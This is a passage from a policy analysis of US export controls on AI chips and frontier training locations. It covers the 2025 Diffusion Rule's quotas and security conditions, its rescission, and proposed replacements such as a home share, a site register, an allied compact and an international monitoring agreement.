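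BIS decides case by case in Saudi Arabia and for large Chinese tenants elsewhere. It has not published criteria for approving a frontier training site. Its January policy on chip sales to China sets out detailed conditions, but a developer planning a campus in Riyadh has no comparable list. Discretion lets BIS respond to facts that a general rule would miss. But a developer may commit billions of dollars before it knows the conditions, and outsiders cannot tell whether BIS treats similar sites alike.

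### Which gaps concern location

One way to test whether location matters is to keep the building, companies, chips and guards the same and change only the country. In the case of the Chinese tenant in Johor, the main danger would be almost the same in Oslo, so the gap in existing tools concerns users. A Huawei cluster raises problems of supply and oversight anywhere outside China. At the French developer's site, better protection against state hackers would help more than moving the site to another allied country. The free movement of model weights is also partly a security problem, because every extra copy needs protection, including copies in the United States.

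For the American developer in a partner state, building in a different country can greatly change the risk. Another host may have independent courts, fewer ties to China or no hostile state within drone range. Good guards and encryption reduce theft, but they do not stop a host from cutting the power, and vetting tenants does not protect them from missiles. The location of model weights matters in these states too, because a host could seize a copy left behind even after the developer had stopped using the site.

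The gaps that depend on location are therefore narrower than the gaps in US jurisdiction. They mostly concern valuable training campuses in states where the government or neighboring countries add a serious risk. BIS already has the power to control exports of new American chips to those states, though it chose to exempt some American companies in the Emirates and Malaysia. A developer that leases a cluster where the chips are already installed is harder for BIS to regulate. BIS could try to control the change of use, but no current rule does so when the tenant is American.

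## What happened to the location quotas of 2025

No current US rule limits where an American developer may train in a friendly country, but one was in US export regulations from January 2025 to November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued this rule, known as the Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions and limits by country, buyer and quantity. Some American companies also had to keep a fixed share of their chips in the United States. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), that kind of requirement had no precedent in US export regulations.

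BIS thought that exporting advanced models, or the chips to train them, raised the risk of theft or diversion, even if the buyer was trustworthy and the country was an ally. But it also expected that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead. So it tried to let computing capacity spread while keeping the largest training clusters in countries it considered low-risk.

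### Three groups of countries

The rule gave the best treatment to the United States and 18 close allies. Ten of the allies were in the European Union: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose countries whose governments acted to keep technology from being diverted and whose companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company located and headquartered in this group could usually get chips without a license if it certified, among other things, that it would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model.

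For arms-embargoed countries and Macau, BIS kept its existing policy of refusing nearly all applications.

Every other country fell into a middle group. Gibson Dunn notes that this group included some members of NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel and Singapore. Poland was one of the 17 EU members outside the group of close allies. The exemption depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where the data center was, so a Polish cloud company could not use it even for a data center in Berlin.

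BIS sorted countries mainly by how well they controlled technology and did not consider their exposure to military attack. Taiwan and South Korea are both within range of a hostile neighbor's missiles, yet an American company could have put up to half its chips in either. The rule therefore covered only some of the risks that location creates.

### Limits for the middle group

The table shows the main limits in total processing performance (TPP) and in H100s.

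| Limit | TPP | H100s, about |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country allocation for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country allocation with government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

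BIS would normally approve licenses for a middle-group country until the licensed chips reached its allocation, and refuse them after that. A government could double its allocation by committing to protect the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes arrangements that would also align a country's clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States.

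BIS believed the allocation would let buyers develop any model short of the frontier. A single cluster of all 50,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, would take about 59 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the rule began to control a model's weights. A middle-group country could therefore have trained a model that BIS considered worth controlling in 2025, though probably not one at the frontier in 2027.

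Small orders were exempt from licensing, but the chips had to go directly to their owner, not through a distributor. The chips one buyer could import this way in a year would take nearly five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS counted only licensed chips toward the country allocation, so small orders did not reduce it. Thirty buyers could have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's basic allocation for all three years. Using those chips for one training run would have required combining the chips of all thirty owners.

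A company that wanted more could apply to become a national validated end user, unless it came from Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Each approval covered one country. A middle-group company also needed its government to have an arrangement with the United States. BIS set the limits for these companies about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Several companies could hold the status in the same country, and their chips did not count toward that country's allocation.

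### The shares for trusted companies

Companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally could apply to become universal validated end users. One approval then covered data centers in most of the world, but the company had to limit how much of its computing power it put in certain places. BIS measured these shares against all the advanced AI chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

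- At most 25 percent could be outside the United States and the close allies.
- At most 7 percent could be in any one country outside that group.
- US companies had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States.

A US company with one million H100s could therefore put up to 70,000 in the Emirates, and would need at least four middle-group countries to use its full 25 percent. To put 100,000 in the Emirates, it would have to own

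100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.43 million H100s

The next table shows the limits for both companies, and for a company that wanted to put a million H100s in one middle-group country. A million H100s have roughly the computing power of a one-gigawatt campus.

| | Owns 1 million | Wants 100,000 in one country | Wants 1 million in one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total H100s owned | 1,000,000 | 1,430,000 | 14,300,000 |
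| Minimum in the United States | 500,000 | 715,000 | 7,150,000 |
| Maximum outside close allies | 250,000 | 357,000 | 3,570,000 |
| Maximum in one country outside close allies | 70,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

A company that had reached the 7 percent limit would need about 13 more chips elsewhere for each one it added in that country. The limit favored the largest companies and did little to stop capacity from concentrating in one place, since ten companies with a million H100s each could together have put 700,000 in the Emirates.

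The shares applied only to chips a company owned, so they did not restrict a developer that rented its computing power. The 50 percent minimum applied only to companies with universal status. An American company that built only in the United States and close allies could have used the ordinary exemption instead and put most of its chips in Norway, for example.

### Conditions on training and security

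Both kinds of validated company needed permission from BIS to train a closed model outside the United States and its close allies, even "in part", if the training used 10²⁶ operations or more. A run of that size split between Texas and Abu Dhabi would therefore have needed permission. In middle-group countries, the companies could still serve models to customers, and could fine-tune a frontier model if this took no more than a quarter of the original training operations.

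This was the most direct US limit on where companies could train frontier models, but it was unclear how it applied to tenants. The condition covered training by the validated company and its corporate group, as well as computing services for customers from outside the close allies. Neither category covered an American developer that rented a cluster from a validated Emirati company, so BIS would have had to decide whether the cluster's owner was taking part in the training.

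The security conditions required a data center to meet the standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor to certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either a constant guard patrol or a detection system with a response time of 15 minutes. The company had to vet staff, refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military, and have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips. It also had to stop depending on advanced chips and network equipment from Chinese companies.

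A company had to keep frontier weights on machines that no other organization used. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company could allow access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. It also had to report its chips site by site every February and August. BIS could withdraw the company's status if it broke the conditions.

These conditions addressed theft and diversion much more directly than the shares did. They could not protect a site from drones, and a company's plan to prevent seizure might fail against the host state's police.

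### The control on weights

The rule required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and BIS would normally refuse applications for destinations outside the close allies. But the rule exempted companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally. They could store weights in their own data centers in middle-group countries if they met the main security conditions there. An American developer could have served a frontier model from Abu Dhabi, even though it would have needed permission to train one there.

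BIS exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, since a hostile user could download the better model. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as published ones improved.

### What critics said

The rule and its explanation fill 41 pages of the Federal Register, and BIS (2025) lists 67 public comments. The rule required an exporter to work out, before shipping, the buyer's location and headquarters, which exceptions applied and how much of an allocation was left. BIS replied that publishing limits for three years let companies plan, and it expected only about 800 additional filings. Nobody can check that estimate because companies never had to file under the rule. The complaint about complexity is easier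 to assess, because under the rule's text the same data center could fall under different limits depending on who owned the chips.

Foreign governments resented being ranked. In January 2025 the European Commission objected that the rule restricted only some member states, and said the EU should be an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Defenders answered, in Gibson Dunn's summary, that governments in the middle group had not yet adopted the controls on chips and computing that the close allies had. A country could also negotiate for a larger allocation, which gave governments a reason to tighten their controls but did little for an EU member that shared a single market with Germany and still received worse treatment. The objection to ranking has the best evidence behind it, because governments protested before companies had to comply with the rule, and Morrison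 Foerster cites those protests as background to the decision not to enforce it.

Companies argued that the rule could weaken American competitiveness and slow innovation, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. Oracle warned that the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors, and Microsoft expected countries in the middle group to look elsewhere for AI infrastructure. All of these companies had sales at stake, but they could still be right.

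Events since then give little indication of how many buyers the quotas would have driven away. Egypt and Malaysia both considered Huawei chips in 2026 without any quota in force, so buyers have other reasons to look at Chinese hardware. But nobody had confirmed a completed export of Huawei's AI chips by August 2026, which suggests that countries short of Nvidia chips in 2025 would have had trouble replacing them. The quotas might have driven buyers away later, once China had more chips to sell.

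Another criticism was that published weights would let frontier capabilities spread anyway. DeepSeek had published the weights of its V3 model a few weeks before the rule came out. At 40 percent efficiency, the chip-hours DeepSeek reported amount to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. V3 was one of the strongest models of its time, so the number of training operations was an imprecise measure of a model's capabilities. BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge and said it would consider them. The criticism applies mainly to the control on weights. The limits on hardware would still have had some effect, because a published model does not give its users the chips to train the next one.

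Gibson Dunn also doubted that BIS could enforce the rule on foreign models, though this has not been tested. The rule covered closed models trained anywhere on controlled chips, and some foreign developers might not have known or accepted that it applied to them.

### Checking the quotas against 2026

Under the quotas, a national validated end user could have had about 270,000 H100s in one country at the end of 2026. Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's data, has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s. If the record doubles every seven months, that is a gap of about 17 months, while BIS had aimed for twelve. The gap may be smaller, because Colossus 2 may not use all its chips for one training run. Still, the comparison supports the objection that a fixed schedule would soon be out of date. BIS planned yearly reviews, but only to set allocations for the years after 2027.

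The requirement to keep half of all capacity at home would probably have changed little. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States. Suppose American companies own all of that, as well as 56 percent of the rest, the share of foreign AI projects that Richardson and colleagues found they operated. American companies would then have

0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.56) ≈ 0.82

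or 82 percent of their capacity at home. This is rough, because it combines data from different years and treats operating a site as owning its chips. An individual company could also be well below the average. But the industry as a whole was so far above 50 percent that the minimum would have worked as insurance against a large future shift.

The 7 percent limit would have affected real plans, especially in the Gulf. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi has room for roughly a million H100 equivalents, 20 times the Emirates' basic allocation. G42 could have owned about 320,000 of them by 2027 as a national validated end user. Under the 7 percent limit, American companies could have supplied the other 680,000 only if they had about 9.7 million H100s in total or BIS made an exception. The full five-gigawatt campus would have exceeded the limits by much more.

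### Two days before the deadline

Gibson Dunn had expected enough of the rule to survive the change of president to justify companies preparing for it. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department promised a replacement and complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status.

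Companies were due to start complying on May 15, the day President Trump was in Abu Dhabi to unveil the five-gigawatt campus. Under the rule, his largest AI deal, announced that day, would have needed an exception. The timing suggests that a published quota, besides angering foreign governments, makes it harder for a president to offer chips in return for investment or diplomatic support.

The decision is less useful as evidence about location rules in general. A new administration had reasons to drop a rule that its predecessor had issued a week before leaving office, regardless of the rule's content. The new administration also objected to the whole system of worldwide licensing and did not single out the requirement to keep half of a company's capacity at home.

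The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possible replacements, including a stricter worldwide system without country groups, controls on smuggling routes in Southeast Asia, and direct negotiations with individual governments. The administration began with negotiations and added controls on Southeast Asia in November 2026. Neither measure requires companies to build data centers in the United States, though the firm also expected the administration to have to decide how to get the most advanced ones built there.

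### The Warren and Rounds letter

On July 31, 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the Secretaries of Commerce and State to preserve one part of the rule. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), they requested a replacement that would encourage companies to keep most of the infrastructure they use to train frontier models in the United States. They also requested strong security requirements at data centers abroad.

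The senators argued that foreign subsidies could draw the center of AI development away from the United States, along with jobs and control over military applications. Besides semiconductors, they cited solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which American companies commercialized and China later produced at scale. They conceded to critics that the Diffusion Rule was "overly complicated and burdensome" and did not ask to restore its country allocations.

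The senators' home share was also narrower than the Diffusion Rule's, because it covered only chips used to train frontier models. Suppose a company owns a million H100s and uses 400,000 of them for that training. The Diffusion Rule would have required it to keep at least 500,000 of its chips in the United States, whatever they were used for. Under the senators' principle, it would keep more than 200,000 of its training chips there and could put the 600,000 non-training chips anywhere. The senators' approach is closer to the actual concern but harder to check, because the same chips can be used for training and for other work.

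The letter suggests that a home share is politically easier than a ranking of countries. A home share restricts American companies without insulting foreign governments with a low rank, although host countries could still lose investment. It also appeals to members of both parties who care about jobs or about China. Two signatures show only a little support, but members of Congress have since introduced bills with similar conditions.

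### A replacement that never came

In its regulatory agenda for spring 2025, BIS promised "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. On February 26, 2026, it sent a draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it on March 13, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

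The draft tied its requirements to the size of a chip order. This avoids offending countries by ranking them, since Poland and Germany would face the same conditions for the same number of chips. But a requirement based only on size is not a location rule, because it treats a large cluster in Norway like one in a war zone. Buyers also have a reason to split their orders to avoid stricter requirements. The Diffusion Rule had addressed this by adding up everything a buyer received under the small-order exception in a year.

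The withdrawal shows that dropping the country groups was not enough to get a replacement through quickly. Ten months after announcing that it would not enforce the old rule, the administration still had no general rule to replace it. The withdrawal does not prove that this design was unpopular, because agencies withdraw drafts for many reasons, including to rewrite them.

Meanwhile the old rule remained law. Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO rejected that argument on May 12 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It reasoned that refusing to enforce the rule against anyone suspended its licensing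 and reporting requirements in practice, and so changed companies' rights and obligations. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record as *U.S. Government Accountability Office Opinion Letter*.

The decision did not force BIS to enforce the quotas, but it left exporters at legal risk. Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A company that had relied on the announcement would have had a good argument in its defense, but no guarantee of winning.

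The long delay also weakened the license requirement for overseas units of Chinese companies, which was unrelated to the quotas but remained in doubt until May 2026. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, argued that dropping enforcement had partly suspended the limits on selling chips to Chinese firms. BIS maintained that the requirement had applied throughout. Either way, combining unpopular quotas with a widely supported control on China put that control at risk when the quotas were dropped.

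### Removal in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after announcing its rescission. BIS made the change in the final part of its rule on remote access, where it noted that the older rule "has never been enforced". The BIS press release did not mention the removal.

By then, removing the quotas was politically easy because no company had built its data centers to fit them and no government had come to rely on its place among the close allies. Removing the control on weights at the same time mattered more, because that control was a separate safeguard that could have worked without any country quotas.

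BIS still treated countries differently in November, when five countries, all from the old middle group, became subject to a license requirement. But the new requirement sets no quantity limits and exempts American companies, which the 7 percent limit would also have covered.

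## Designs for a new framework

BIS removed the quotas in November 2026, but members of Congress had already drafted bills to restore one of them. Researchers have proposed other ways to govern where companies train AI. Most of these bills and proposals fit one of five designs: a home share for American companies, a security rule for the most sensitive work, a register of large sites, a compact among allies, and an international agreement on monitored sites.

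### A home share in law

In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. This first version addressed the scarcity of chips and had no home share. Its text in the Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would require companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers on the same terms before selling them to an arms-embargoed country.

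Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, included one in the House version that October. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would create the status of "trusted United States person". A company with that status "may not transfer or install a majority of its aggregate total processing performance" outside the United States. The program would work like this:

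1. BIS consults the public and writes the standards within 120 days after the bill becomes law.
2. A company applies. It must have physical and cyber security measures against diversion, keep at least half its computing power in the United States, and have no owner from China or another country of concern with more than 10 percent.
3. Once BIS approves the company, it can send chips without the usual licenses to any country that is not of concern, as long as it keeps owning and controlling them.
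4. The company submits to an audit, or attests to its compliance, every year.

Companies therefore have to meet the home-share requirement only if they want the exemption. American companies already need no license to send chips to Norway or Malaysia, so the exemption would matter most in Saudi Arabia, and in the Emirates for unlisted companies such as Anthropic. The bill waives only two older sections of the regulations, so exempt companies would still be subject to the new control on large Chinese tenants.

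This design addresses the worry that American AI as a whole could come to depend on foreign sites, but it does little about any particular site. A trusted company with a million H100s could put 500,000 of them in a single Saudi campus and train its next frontier model there, because the bill sets no limit per country and does not distinguish training from other work. American companies also appear to be far from the limit. If they keep about 82 percent of their capacity at home, as the earlier estimate suggests, their foreign capacity could grow to about four and a half times its current size before it matched what they have in the United States now.

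Most companies would face low direct costs, mainly for audits and better security. The design could fail if BIS does not count whole corporate groups, because a company could then hold its Norwegian chips in a separate affiliate and leave them out of the calculation.

Critics have mostly attacked the right of first refusal. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that the bill would keep American chip makers from getting fair prices and would speed up China's AI development. Nvidia warned of restrictions like the Diffusion Rule's, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies replied that customers have wanted more Nvidia chips than the factories could make since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have left one fewer for buyers elsewhere. His reply is a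 good defense of first refusal but doesn't address the home share. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* has the better argument for that, describing a nearly identical program as a way to offer allies AI as a service while the processors stay American-owned.

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. LegisLetter's *H.R. 5885* reports that the House version was still in committee in April 2026. By then the home share requirement had moved to another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over chip licenses for China. According to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, the House version of that bill would also bar trusted companies from installing a majority of their computing power abroad. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) also has a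 trusted-company program. It would make the location of computing power a test in US export law by requiring officials to certify, before licensing chips for China, that the sale won't hurt the American lead in "total nationally installed processing power capacity".

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to this year's defense package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House leaders released the package five days later. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the package would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and make Commerce require licenses for remote access to AI chips. It does not mention a home share, which negotiators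 may have dropped.

### A security rule for frontier training

A workload rule would regulate what a company does at a site instead of how many chips it has there. Companies could do the most sensitive work only in buildings that meet a set security level, in countries the government has approved. The rule could follow the principle in Egan's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which is to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and offer other partners computing power below that level. The Diffusion Rule included a version of this by requiring permission to train large closed models elsewhere.

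Inference clusters also hold weights, so sensitive work should include training a closed model with at least 10²⁶ operations, storing its weights, and using it for unreleased research.

The security level is harder to choose. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5, the highest level, achievable by 2028 or 2029, so a rule that required it now would stop frontier training in the United States as well as abroad. Officials could require SL4 now, which should stop most operations by the leading state hackers, and announce a date when SL5 will become mandatory.

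Before approving a country, officials could ask whether independent courts there review government orders, whether a hostile state's drones can reach the site, and how close the host's ties to a rival are. The Senate's GAIN text has a usable test for those ties. It counts a country as a country of concern if US intelligence believes it is hosting, or plans to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an arms-embargoed state.

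Suppose an American developer wants to lease a new 200-megawatt campus in Johor, Malaysia, from a Singaporean operator. With the assumptions used earlier for such operators, the campus holds about 71,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The developer plans to train for 60 days at 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

71,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.18 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations

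The run is well over the threshold, so the developer needs a permit.

| Stage | Evidence | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Application, before construction | Size of the run, owners of the site and operator, building and network plans, Malaysian law on access to data | Whether the country qualifies and the design can reach SL4 |
| Inspection, before any weights arrive | Chip serial numbers, results of test break-ins, staff records, measured limit on outgoing data | Whether the building matches the plans |
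| Training | Chip-hours, electricity use, access logs, security incidents | Whether the run matches the permit |
| Change of operator | New owners, staff and suppliers, control of encryption keys, plan for the weights | Whether to issue a new permit or order the weights out |

At the application stage, Malaysia has to agree in writing to admit American inspectors. The government might accept this to get the campus, or it might object to foreign officials inspecting a building on its territory, which would end the application.

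The inspectors then try to break in, both physically and over the network. They also test the outgoing connection by sending a two-terabyte file. If the plans specified a limit of one megabit a second and the file goes through in an hour, the site fails, and the developer can use the site only for less sensitive work until the developer fixes the problem.

The permit allows the training run to use 71,000 chips for 60 days, or about 102 million chip-hours. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such records as usable for monitoring now. An operator could falsify the records, so inspectors would compare them with the electricity meter. The chips and their servers draw about 142 megawatts at full load, so another month at that level would be hard to hide.

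A year later, the Singaporean operator agrees to sell its business to a company in which a Chinese state fund has a large minority stake. The permit names the operator, so it does not pass to the buyer. The developer has to notify BIS before the sale closes and report who owns the buyer, which staff will stay, any new suppliers, and the contract terms on who may enter the server halls. If BIS refuses, the developer copies its weights to an approved site, destroys the encryption keys in Johor and has the drives shredded in front of an inspector. The inspector can confirm that the drives were destroyed but can't rule out that someone copied the weights earlier. Washington could make its own developer leave, but it probably couldn't block the sale, since neither company is American and the buyer's headquarters may not be in China.

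This rule would cover valuable training campuses in states that add serious risk, the biggest location gap found in the six cases. It would also cover Norway, where officials now have no right even to be told about a frontier site. It would not cover a French developer training in France.

The main cost of the review is delay. A three-month delay in opening a site of this size would cost about $270 million, based on the Carnegie model's figures. Officials could avoid most of this by reviewing plans before construction and inspecting halls as builders finish them.

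The rule could fail if companies get around its definition of sensitive work, for instance by splitting a run among several sites and reporting each part as a small run. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would also become outdated as methods improve. And a president could approve a country as a diplomatic favor, whatever the inspectors thought. Egan would answer the complaint that such a policy shuts partners out by offering them something they want more, good access to useful AI applications. She argues that this would give them less reason to demand frontier computing of their own.

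### A register of sites and chips

Officials can only inspect sites they know about, so a register would require whoever owns or runs a large cluster to report its location, chips, power supply, operator and main tenants. They would update the entry twice a year and whenever the operator changed. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would compare the entries with exporters' shipping records and satellite images.

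President Biden's 2023 order on AI included part of this by requiring reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s computing with 16-bit numbers. BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order before BIS finished the rule. Ansari concludes from the order that such reporting is administratively possible, though nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete.

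The register's usefulness would depend on its threshold. At 100,000 H100s, the register would miss a site the size of Huawei's in Horinger, which has the equivalent of 81,000. At 760, the level in BIS's remote-access rule, it would include many ordinary business data centers. A threshold of about 10,000 H100s would catch any site that could contribute much to a frontier run.

Registers cost little to run compared with licensing, but a list of every large cluster, with details of its power supply and security, would help anyone who wanted to attack one. Iran has already published a map of the Abu Dhabi campus. Epoch AI finds large sites from public images, so their locations are not much of a secret, but the other details are secret and BIS would have to guard them.

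Owners can also lie about where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, which Republican representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to verify chips' locations. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from that July, would allow several methods. Two of them need no new technology. An exporter could use regular audits at the buyer's site, or certification by an American company that it still controls the chips. An August version, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would apply to chips exported a year or more after the bill became law.

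The draft also accepts location checks by "ping". A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 100 kilometers. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within one millisecond, it is no more than 100 kilometers away, so it could be in a data center in Johor. From Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, the answer would take at least 38 milliseconds. Someone cheating can delay an answer but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. A slow answer proves little, because an overloaded network could delay the answer from a chip in Johor just as much. The method therefore needs trusted servers near every place where chips are supposed to be.

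In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software, first for its Blackwell chips, that can estimate which country a chip is in from communication delays. Installing the software is optional, so smugglers won't install it.

Location checks can make foreign buyers less willing to trust American chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in a chip it was selling there, and buyers in other countries could have similar fears about hardware that reports to an American server. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that the checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. It argues that without them BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and generous exports, which increase smuggling.

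That argument is strong for stopping smuggling but weaker for controlling training. A Chinese customer who rents a cluster in Johor will pass every location check, because the chips are where they should be. The requirement would also not cover chips exported before it starts, including those already in the Gulf.

The Chip Security Act has moved faster than any other part of these designs. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to the wtfvote.us tracker page *Chip Security Act*. The defense bill released on December 8 would require businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days.

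### A compact among allies

Washington would learn from a register about a site near London or Perth, but the register would not settle what Washington or the host government may do there. Egan proposes an agreement to settle this. It would use AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, to make the two allies trusted partners in frontier AI. They would help American developers get around shortages of power and sites at home. Egan worked in the Australian prime minister's department before she joined CNAS, and Australia would be one of the main beneficiaries.

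Under AUKUS, approved companies in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have been able to exchange much defense technology without individual US licenses since September 2024. A compact on training sites could follow the same pattern. The governments would agree on one security standard, inspect the sites in their own countries, and accept one another's results. An American developer could then use a certified site in Australia on the same terms as one in Texas. Each host would promise not to demand model weights or cut off power without first consulting the developer's home government. In return, the partners could reserve part of each site for one another's defense or research projects.

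The promise about weights would be the most valuable part and the hardest to negotiate. Britain's secret order to Apple shows that a close ally will use its powers over an American company when it thinks it must. A compact could limit such orders for certified sites, which no American law can do. The compact would leave out Norway, Canada and Japan unless the members let them join.

There is also little capacity to share so far, since Australia has no known major AI cluster. British projects take ten months longer than American ones, a delay that would cut the value of a 100-megawatt site by about $450 million in the Carnegie model. Mutual recognition would save some paperwork but would not speed up a British grid connection. Sites abroad will look better by comparison if American developers run out of places to build, and Egan's case rests mainly on that possibility.

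A compact could fail because a careless inspectorate in one member country would expose the models of all three. It could also revive the resentment that the Diffusion Rule caused among excluded allies, though a treaty that members choose to join is easier to defend than a ranking drawn up in Washington.

### Declared and monitored sites worldwide

None of these designs covers a Chinese developer that trains on Chinese chips in China, and only an international agreement could. Ansari lists several proposals, including one by the researcher Haydn Belfield for an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. Belfield models them on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

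In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, published a full draft agreement titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would find and count its members' AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Members could train models using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision, and nobody could use more.

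A cluster small enough to go undeclared couldn't break the draft's ban in any useful time, because 16 H100s running at 40 percent efficiency would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But the draft goes much further than a rule on location. DeepSeek's V3, a model from 2024, took more than three times as many operations as the draft allows. An agreement only about location could keep the declarations and monitoring, drop the ban, and let members train frontier models at declared sites.

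Either version depends on detecting violations. Ansari notes that inspectors could already find large data centers from electricity records and infrared images, but these can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software can recognize training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, at least when nobody is trying to fool it. If it checked 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 were secret training runs, and was right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, it would find 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. Inspectors could follow up all 68 alarms in a friendly country, but in a hostile one each would cause a diplomatic incident.

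Meters built into the chips would be more reliable, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites estimates that developing the meters would take 18 months to four years, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated in a few factories that governments can easily supervise.

Ansari replies to skeptics that tampering with the equipment only has to leave traces, as in nuclear inspections; it doesn't have to be impossible. The institute thinks its agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concedes that they lack the political will.

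North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. An AI agreement would carry a similar risk, because a country that left would keep its chips and could turn a declared site into a secret one in a day.

### The designs compared

The times in the table are rough. The times for the home share and the register come from deadlines in the bills. The time for the compact is based on the three years between the announcement of AUKUS and its licensing exemption, and the time for the international agreement is based on time estimates for on-chip meters.

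| Design | Legal basis | Time to put in place | Information needed | Dependence on other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home share | BIS regulation or a new statute | Three to four months after a law passes | Each company's chips, by country | Low |
| Workload rule | Controls on chips and weights; a statute for full coverage | Months for the rule, years for secure buildings | Size of runs, security, ownership, host law | Hosts must admit inspectors |
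| Register and location checks | Reporting rules; a statute for most exported chips | About a year | Location, chips, operators, tenants | Low for American operators, high for others |
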